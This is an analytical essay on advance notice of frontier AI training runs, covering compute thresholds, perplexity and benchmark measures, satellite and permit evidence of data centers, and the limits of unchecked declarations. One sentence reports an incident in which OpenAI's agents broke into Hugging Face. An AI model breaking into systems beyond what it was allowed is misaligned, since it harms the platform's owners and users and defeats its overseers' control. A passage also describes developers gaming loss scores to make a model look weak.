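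Amodei has also adopted a short standstill at this point. Lotz reports that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls the rule experimental. It is voluntary, and the company decides which models qualify, but it suggests that developers can accept a waiting period at this stage.

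### How long a run takes

Four numbers determine the size of a run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, together perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same cluster would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than three days.

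Actual durations are hard to find because the large laboratories usually keep secret how much computation they use for training, for competitive reasons. Nesov guesses that the run Anthropic has put off until January will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The cluster in the example would need 434 days for that, and few companies would wait so long for a model that competitors might overtake before it was finished. A cluster with the power of a million such chips would need 43 days. As long as developers expand their clusters along with their runs, the largest runs should continue to take weeks or a few months.

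A battleship took three years or more to build, nearly 40 times as long as the 29-day run. A navy notified four months before keel-laying had at least 40 months before it might meet the ship at sea. If a government announced the run in the example four months before its start, the rival would have six months before the company's staff began to use the model, or two months if the run could start as soon as it was announced.

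### A four-month wait before a four-week run

The naval standstill lasted 120 days, about a ninth of the time it took to build a battleship. Neither the same wait nor a proportional one is attractive for AI training. A 120-day wait would be more than four times as long as the example run, while a proportional wait would be about three days, barely enough for a foreign ministry to pass the notice to someone who understood it.

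The full four months' notice would not delay a developer that settled its plans early enough. A company that wanted to start training in January could send its notice in September and spend the autumn preparing, as navies did when they ordered guns before laying the keel. But AI developers have more reason to change their plans. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text. The error score, called loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, loss would fall by about 0.05 during a 120-day wait, a drop that used to take more than two years, so a training recipe announced in September could look dated by January.

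Under the naval rule, an important design change restarted the wait. Applied to AI, that rule would penalize developers for using what they had learned since sending the notice, and some would respond by giving vague notices or starting with an inferior training recipe. Amodei describes even six weeks as a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that had to restart a four-month wait would lose almost three times as much time.

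It makes more sense to base the waiting period on what the recipient could do in that time. In a month or two, a government could ask questions, warn the people who defend its networks and arrange to test the model when it came out. Even four months would be too short to build a large data center. A wait of 30 to 60 days would therefore keep much of the practical value of a four-month wait. Negotiators could also have the wait restart only if the planned total of FLOP rose sharply, so that a developer could improve its training recipe without having to wait again.

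### FLOP as a measure of size

FLOP resembles tonnage in two ways that matter for a notice rule. A developer can calculate a training run's FLOP before it begins, just as a designer could calculate a ship's displacement before the keel was laid. Both figures also track cost, so the biggest projects are likely to exceed any sensible threshold.

Both also need a careful definition. The naval treaties supplied one for tonnage, but in 2024 Heim and Koessler found no standard method of counting for training. They preferred the broader term "operations" because developers may not always use floating-point arithmetic. The precision of the numbers matters too, because a chip usually works about twice as fast when it stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16. Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. If the cluster in the example ran twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, it would reach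 10^26 operations in about two weeks instead of four. Under a treaty that did not specify the format, very similar runs would be counted as different sizes.

Training compute is least comparable to tonnage as a limit on performance. Naval architects improved their designs, but a ship of 35,000 tons could carry only so much armor and so many guns, and German designers could not honestly fit the *Bismarck* they wanted into that weight. AI developers face no comparable minimum of compute for a given level of performance. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and in some cases with much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the statement to Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, who said that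 outsiders generally overestimate its use of compute. According to the user backslashN, who started the LessWrong thread, McCandlish also said that the figure includes post-training.

A treaty that required notice only above 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of those models. Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, were probably exceptions. If so, a rival would have received notice of the biggest steps but not of several smaller ones. McCandlish argued that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP misses some capable models. He said the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had fallen outside regulation as a result. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

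Smaller companies have made even larger savings. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the American start-up Magic, reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP. A base model has finished pretraining but not post-training. Magic's run cost about $500,000 and used around 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half as much as OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Magic then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times as much computation, which predicted text better than any publicly available open base model. That run was still less than a sixth of the European threshold. The ratio of fifty implies that DeepSeek's own pretraining took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the European and American thresholds, although DeepSeek V4 Pro is one of the Chinese models that the American government would most like to know about.

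Lowering the threshold by a single yearly rate based on such results could mislead. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A government that measured the gain on the largest runs would overestimate what someone could do with a small cluster. Magic's run is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument, because it was small and the saving was enormous.

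Nesov's guesses about Fable are more moderate. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that arrived later in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set just below 3 × 10^26 would then have been out of date within the year, though a country would still need a large cluster to repeat the work. A commenter in the same thread concluded, more gloomily, that secret projects are easier than people had thought.

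Post-training further weakens the link between training computation and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more pretraining computation would. Yet fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the computation, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. They recommended counting pretraining alone, because the research linking computation to performance did so and because measuring every later adjustment is impractical. That was reasonable in 2024, but it looks less so after two years of developers relying increasingly on reinforcement learning. A recital of the European act already calls for adding up computation across all stages before release. That total would still leave out what a model gains from longer inference.

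### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They think a compute threshold should only identify models that deserve a closer look, and other tests should then decide what precautions a developer must take. Better measures of danger, such as test results and the number of users, are available only after a model has been trained or released. FLOP is easy to calculate, and a developer who reduces it to avoid a threshold will generally get a weaker model if methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler also expected more efficient methods to gradually make any fixed threshold less effective.

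The proviso about methods has turned out to matter more than they expected. Even so, their argument suits an advance notice better than it suits most regulation. A threshold that catches a harmless model wastes a page of the sender's writing and a few minutes of the recipient's time, while one that misses an important model defeats the only purpose of the notice. An agreement on notice can therefore set a low threshold, which makes Anthropic's 10^25 easier to defend than 10^26.

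The drawback of a low threshold is the number of notices it would trigger. Kumar and Manning expected 45 to 148 released models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, and a median of 165 above 10^25. They also expected the number of new models to grow each year. Their forecast relied on public estimates of each model's training computation, and if outsiders overestimated other companies' figures as they did Anthropic's, the true counts could be lower. But the forecast left out models that developers never release, which a rival would also want to know about.

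They also examined a threshold that moves with the largest run to date. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. A small office in each capital could comfortably handle that number. But the threshold would rise as the largest run grew, while gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it. If Nesov is right about Anthropic's next run, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, above most of the Claude models of 2026. Governments would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may be keeping secret.

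A fixed threshold of 10^25, reviewed every year, seems the better choice for now. It would produce more notices than officials would want to read, but they could sort them by size and concentrate on the largest runs. It would not catch a run like Magic's. A threshold low enough to do so would also cover a great many ordinary projects, so other measures would have to help catch such runs.

### Perplexity

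On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one such measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors of text, so developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts. A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so people also call the loss "log-perplexity".

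A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 37 percent would have a loss of 0.99; at 50 percent, its loss would be 0.69. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news' summary of OpenAI's announcement, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

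Pachocki wanted to use loss to set a limit, with developers promising not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and says developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. So a government could also use loss in a notice, announcing the expected figure along with the planned FLOP. That would fix the worst fault of FLOP, because a more efficient training recipe would give a lower loss for the same computation.

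Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and objecting to loss as the basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to do much of its useful work. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of the reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also worry about methods left unused under a limit, because another developer could steal them or the company could catch up very quickly once the limit ended. They would still welcome a limit if a reasonable third party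 judged compliance.

Those objections about incentives have much less force against a notice, which stops nobody from training a better model. But loss still misses gains from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that period OpenAI's models improved almost entirely through post-training and the move to reasoning, so a rival that received only loss figures would have thought OpenAI was making little progress. Loss has improved rapidly since GPT-5.3, and it would have been a useful warning in 2026.

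Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose the values of −ln *p* for a passage add up to 60 for each of two models. The model that divides the passage into 60 tokens has a loss of 1.0, and the one that divides it into 80 has a loss of 0.75, although both predicted it equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look better than they are. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of this difference.

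Agreeing on the test text is harder. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own private code, which no rival could use to check or compare results. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a common dataset. The dataset would have to stay secret from the developers, who could otherwise train on it, and two rival governments would have to trust whoever kept it.

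A developer could also make a strong model look weak. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z because it gives zero probability to every token containing one. Its loss on normal text is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but a developer could use subtler ones, such as adding training data that worsens the score. Larsen and colleagues suggest having auditors read the training code and datasets. A company might accept that from an auditor it chose, but probably not from one sent by a rival government.

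### Benchmark scores

A notice could instead describe what the model can do. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a Capabilities Index that puts models on a single scale. A table accompanying its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 a score of 154, with a margin of error from about 152 to 158. An index like this reflects post-training, which loss does not. When reasoning models arrived, the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast as before.

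Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has equal steps. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but one point on a benchmark may be trivial in one part of the scale and momentous in another. This would be a serious problem for a treaty that limited models to a certain score. It matters less for a notice, since the recipient mainly wants to know whether the new model is better than anything before it, and a ranking is enough for that. Tonnage did not have equal steps as a measure of fighting strength either, since a ship 10 percent heavier was not 10 percent better in battle.

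The greater weakness of benchmark scores is timing, since a score in an advance notice could only be a forecast. Benchmarks also become obsolete, so governments would have to keep agreeing on new ones. Lorica notes that this has happened to many benchmarks, while loss has remained informative.

One way around this could be to follow the naval system, which required two sets of figures for each ship, one before keel-laying and one after completion. A government could announce the start date, planned FLOP and expected loss before the main run, then report the actual totals and the results of agreed tests after post-training. The second report should come before the developer uses the model in its own research, because the developer may already have a better model by the time it releases this one.

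## What a rival can see without being told

A naval attaché who saw a huge hull on a slipway could tell that it was a battleship and, from its size, roughly how powerful it would be, even if the builder had misstated the weight. An observer of AI has to find out the equivalent facts about a training run separately. Satellite images can show a large data center a year or more before it opens, but they seldom show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers, and they can't show what the model will be able to do.

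### Buildings and cooling

Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which compares satellite images of AI data centers with permits and company statements. The earliest physical sign is cleared land, which is visible even in the coarse, free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch's database took between just over a year and 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Even the fastest site gave observers about three times the four months' warning that the naval treaty required.

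A large new building could still be a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together identify an AI data center: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment also shows how big the operation is, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type and the number and size of its fans, then calculates:

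power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which nearly matches the figure in a permit. Other estimates are rougher, but Epoch expects 80 percent of its figures for computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

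Estimating computing capacity from power adds another error, because some chips do much more work per watt than others. Epoch expresses capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match a site's peak speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, while Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 on 237 megawatts. Google's chips provide about 1.8 times as much computing per megawatt. An observer who knew a site's power exactly but guessed the wrong chips could still misjudge its computing capacity by nearly a factor of two.

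Despite these errors, the overall trend is clear. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, which is equivalent to growing 3.3 times a year. The finding rests on only ten records, and when Epoch varied them at random to simulate errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. For record-holding sites, Epoch expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity and within three months of the true opening date. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months. The capacity estimates are accurate enough for a rival's planners, but the opening dates could be off by three months, which is longer than many training runs last.

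### Power supply

Satellite images of the power supply can show whether a site is running. Epoch judged that buildings at Horinger were in operation partly from the streaks of color that moving fans leave in such images. Exhaust gases can also reveal a site. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) uses a NASA instrument to measure pollution from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, the largest operating data center in the United States. Its owner, SpaceXAI, started running turbines near the site in late 2025, and the instrument first detected their plume in December.

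The first measurement put emissions at 530 kilograms an hour, give or take 220. After February 2026 they averaged 870, give or take 165. Emissions rose later than the number of turbines, so some turbines were apparently idle, which a photograph would not have shown. But the method worked only because most of the turbines lacked modern pollution controls. Gauld and colleagues calculate that they could not have detected emissions at the level expected under the site's permit, which was about a nineteenth of what they measured. The method also can't measure the electricity that a site takes from the public grid.

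A rival may get better instruments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can record heat in patches 3.5 meters across. Waste heat from roofs, chillers and substations might be visible at that resolution, though the report leaves this for future research.

### Filings, chip sales and hiring

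Permits often reveal a builder's plans before there is much to photograph. Data centers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their backup generators, and the application may give the number of generators, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Epoch found six sources on the power capacity of OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, and their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. The main weakness of permits is that they record plans, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

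Companies' own announcements are less dependable. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures at its Ajman site were complete. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a satellite image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, xAI (now SpaceXAI) had permission for 15 gas turbines at its first Colossus site, but aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. A government could use such images to check a rival's notices about construction.

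Chip sales show how much computing the world is adding, but not where the chips go. The totals are based on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. They also arrive late. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Epoch published that estimate on 4 November, five weeks after the quarter ended. The cloud company CoreWeave said in late 2025 that it could put new hardware into service within weeks, so some of those chips may have been in use by then.

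Hiring is the least studied of the signs a rival can see. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found only two that included monitoring where AI researchers work. They don't separately estimate how reliable this method is. If well-known researchers suddenly moved to one company, a rival might suspect an ambitious project, but couldn't tell from the move when a run would start or how large it would be.

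### Does the facility exist?

Outsiders can find most large data centers that nobody is trying to hide. Epoch estimated that its database covered 26 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of March 2026 and 46 percent by 3 December, though the later figure could be from 30 to 79 percent. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants should be able to find more than a research group can.

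Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The table combines their findings with the time each cluster would need for a training run, again assuming a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip and 40 percent utilization.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Visibility if nobody hides the site |
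|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days | Easy to detect |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | Mostly detectable, from its unusually large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | Hard to detect, since its chillers resemble a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 79 years | No distinctive outward sign |

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is close to the smallest run outsiders can detect, since 10,000 chips could complete such a run in a month. A satellite would probably miss a cluster of 1,000 chips, which could repeat the larger of Magic's two efficient runs in about six weeks.

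The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Other industries also cause false alarms. Cryptocurrency mines, for example, use power as steadily as data centers do. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts.

Active concealment would make detection harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They also used sales figures to look for an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20.2 million H100s, and Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much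 of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s is about the size of Colossus 2. But the missing chips probably belong to many small owners, and nobody has shown they are in one place.

These gaps explain why verification researchers rely little on photographs. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public sources as less robust supplements to their main methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and the chips are closer to the activity that governments care about. Their approach would need either inspectors to count the chips in each data center or chips that can report their own location, and both would require the owner's cooperation.

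### Is it training a model?

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as a place that may train models, run finished ones or host experiments, so finding one does not show which of these it is doing. The user can also be uncertain. Epoch knows a good deal about the Omaha site but marks its user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". In June 2026 it projected that a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2027, about three times the size of Colossus 2. Its data listed no owner or user for the chips.

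A data center's user can also change without any visible construction. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes Anthropic's agreement to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Satellite images would have shown the same building before and after the deal. It is similarly difficult to tell AI data centers from ordinary ones. According to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), public disclosures are so sparse that a model trained on them could identify likely AI sites but could not classify sites with certainty.

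A rival trying to account for every large cluster would have many sites to examine. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If the total was about 16 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch thinks likely, more than 8 million were doing other work, such as choosing advertisements or running smaller companies' models. Those would be enough for 80 clusters of 100,000 chips, each able to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. The rival would also have to watch the leading laboratories' own sites, because they serve customers as well as train models.

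Scher and Thiergart think an observer would struggle to tell what chips are doing from their power use alone if a well-resourced state wanted to deceive the observer, though it might become feasible if the observer could first study the code for a while. They see particular promise in limiting how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips. The chips could still generate text for customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, though not to the code.

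Scher and Thiergart also describe compute accounting, in which the operator logs all its chips' work and a verifier reruns some of it. The reruns need computers that both sides trust, which would be hard to arrange. The operator then has to show that the chip time left unexplained is too little for a large training run.

The operator would have to account for nearly all of the cluster's computation. At the speeds used in the table, 100,000 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the operator could explain 95 percent of that, the remaining 5 percent would be enough for a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10^25. To rule out a run at the threshold, the operator would need to explain about 97 percent.

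Baker and colleagues also describe devices that would record the data passing between chips or the power they draw, but most of this equipment still needs years of research. All of these methods require the owner to give outsiders some access, which weakens security. Of the six main methods they describe, only spying might work without the other state's consent, and they say it is unclear how effective it would be. A whistleblower could also reveal a secret run, but a government can't count on one coming forward.

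### What will the model be able to do?

Outside observers can learn least about the model itself. An observer who knows a site's capacity can calculate the largest training run it could complete in a given time. Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could perform roughly 10^27 FLOP in a month. But a developer might use the site for a run a hundred times smaller and spend the rest of the month serving customers. The amount of computing used is also only a rough guide to a model's ability, and outsiders overestimated that amount for Anthropic's 2026 models.

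Once a developer releases a model, a rival can test it like any other customer. Before release, the rival would need the developer's help. Scher and Thiergart discuss ways for countries to test each other's models, for example on secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved. The country doing the testing would have to be sure it was testing the real model, and neither side would want to reveal its secrets to the other. Even if engineers solved both problems, the tests might miss important abilities, because the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage.

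### How visible is a large run?

People who consider large runs visible can point to the industry's scale and its small number of suppliers. Epoch estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. In June 2026 Epoch looked at every known site that might become the world's largest and concluded that none would be much bigger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If that is right, a rival had more than a year's warning of how much computing power any single site could provide.

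Scher and Thiergart expect developers to train their largest models at a few big sites if no agreement restricts them, and violators to train covertly if one does. A developer that only has to announce a run has less reason to hide it, so an agreement on notice should be easier to monitor from outside than a ban on the same runs.

The opposing case is that the previous argument covers only the construction of data centers, which may finish years before a particular run begins. A run may also use more than one site. Epoch says that linking several campuses into one training cluster is still uncommon, but developers have already done it on a smaller scale. Estimates based on the capacity of single sites could therefore understate the largest possible run. A foreign customer might rent the chips, and the finished model might never go on sale. In autumn 2026, Anthropic had unreleased models that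 were stronger than any it sold, and satellites had not revealed them.

The second argument is stronger on whether notice would tell a rival anything new. Observers can learn roughly how much computing a country has and when it will have more. They usually can't learn that a frontier run will start on 1 March, or even that one is under way, and a notice would supply those facts. Observation can still expose a false notice that claims more computing than a site can provide. If a government announced a month-long run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP at Horinger, a rival could work out that the site was too small. A notice that understated a run would be much harder to catch, because the developer could say its customers were using the extra computing.

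### The United States and China

Chinese officials can learn a lot about American sites from public sources, without using spies. Mississippi regulators published the date on which each gas turbine arrived at the Colossus 2 power plant. OpenAI disclosed that the total power capacity of its data centers rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later. Local opponents also publicize details, and the residents' campaign in Memphis drew attention to the extra turbines.

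China's sites are harder to follow but still visible. Epoch used mostly images to track Horinger from land clearing in October 2023 to the opening of its first building in June 2025. Some documents also helped, including a local government's announcement in September 2026 that another building had passed a completion check. Other projects are known mainly from the press. DeepSeek is reportedly planning a site of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, part of which could open in late 2027 or early 2028. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that the reports come from unnamed sources and that the company has not confirmed them.

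American analysts can also use shortages to estimate China's capacity. Epoch AI used the supply of high-bandwidth memory to estimate how many chips Huawei can make. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. This estimate is useful because it holds even if observers have missed much of the smuggling. The sites that Epoch has measured are consistent with this gap. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Horinger could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks, assuming 40 percent utilization and chips working at half their peak 8-bit speed.

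Rented computing is the largest gap in what the United States knows. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much computing its companies rent from cloud providers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a supercomputer's location does not show who uses it. Epoch estimates that a site at Nusajaya in Malaysia had the equivalent of 280,000 H100s in January 2026, more than twice as many as Alibaba's large site at Zhangbei in northern China. Epoch's data did not name the Nusajaya site's user, so an outsider could not tell whose models it ran.

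ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. The United States could regulate many of those companies directly, so it could learn about some Chinese runs without asking Beijing or relying on satellite images. China has no comparable power over the American companies that build and rent most of the largest sites. It can read more about their buildings than Americans can about China's, but it would still need a notice or a spy to know when a run was about to begin.

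## Whether a notice that nobody checks can reassure a rival

A government hiding a large training run would tell its rivals it had none, and so would an honest government that had none. The statement alone therefore gives a rival little reason to change its mind.

Suppose analysts in one capital think there is a 30 percent chance that the other country has a secret run under way. The other government then issues a denial. An honest government would always do so, and a cheating one would do so 95 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such cases, 300 involve a secret run and produce 285 false denials, while the other 700 produce 700 true ones. The chance that a given denial is false is therefore 285 out of 985:

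P(secret run | denial) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.29

The denial has lowered the estimated chance of a secret run by about one percentage point. Suppose the analysts ignore it and search with satellites, trade data and spies, and that their search would catch 60 percent of secret runs and never raise a false alarm. The search would find nothing in 820 cases, including 120 of the 300 secret runs, so if the analysts find nothing, the estimate falls to about 15 percent.

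| What the analysts learn | Chance of a secret run |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 30% |
| A denial that 95% of cheats would issue | 29% |
| A denial that only half of cheats would issue | 18% |
| A search that catches 60% of secret runs finds nothing | 15% |
| The same search finds nothing, and the government issues the 95% denial | 14% |

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that carry no expense or penalty in themselves. Such statements can be informative when both parties want the same outcome. A pilot who tells the control tower which runway she is heading for, for example, has no reason to lie. A government with a secret training run does have a reason, so its denial is informative only if lying is risky. As the third row of the table shows, if fear of exposure kept half of all cheats from issuing the denial, the denial alone would reassure a rival almost as much as the search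 would. Some governments do hold back, as Japan did in 1938 when it refused to give assurances that would have been false.

### What an unchecked notice can still do

A notice can explain activity that would otherwise look suspicious. Suppose the analysts put the chance of a secret run at 30 percent, then see a large cluster suddenly start drawing full power. If they would expect to see this in 60 percent of cases with a secret run and 20 percent of cases without one, their estimate rises to 56 percent. If the government had announced two weeks earlier that a run would start at that site on that day, they would have expected the surge either way, and their estimate would stay at 30 percent.

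The announcement has to come before the run, because a government that explains itself afterward can fit its story to whatever the rival has seen. After anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed people nearby, officials blamed tainted meat for more than a decade. Even so, a developer could announce a small run in advance and then carry out a much larger one on the same chips.

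A specific notice can also be proved false later. If a government declares a training run of 10^26 FLOP and a rival discovers that it used 10^27, the rival has caught it lying and can show the declaration to allies and to its own legislature. Had the government said nothing, the rival would have learned only about the model. Developers could strengthen this effect without giving away secrets by using a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one word of the document changes the string. A developer could send the string before the run and the full plan a year later, when it was no longer sensitive. The rival could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the plan, though not that the developer had followed it.

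False notices are usually exposed late, however. Germany's false figure for the *Bismarck* was exposed only after the ship had sunk, and a training run may be over in a month. The threat of exposure works best on governments that expect to need their credibility again.

A government can also exaggerate its strength. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the United States, whose Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have held back if Moscow had proved its claims.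 That seems doubtful, since the United States could afford to catch up and quickly did. The episode does suggest that governments believe an unchecked boast more readily than an unchecked denial, because a planner who wrongly dismisses a threat is blamed more than one who overreacts.

Finally, regular notices create a routine, and a rival will see if they stop. Notices of missile launches provide the longest record of how this works between hostile powers.

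### Notices of missile launches

On 31 May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other before launching any long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the notice must arrive at least 24 hours ahead and give the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The two governments send it through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices they set up in 1987. The aim, according to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), was to reduce the risk of misinterpretation, miscalculation or accident.

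The statement also explains how the two governments agreed so quickly. Negotiators had already drafted nearly identical language for START, a much larger nuclear weapons treaty that was still unfinished, with its limits in dispute. In mid-May the United States proposed signing the clause separately, and the two sides did so about two weeks later.

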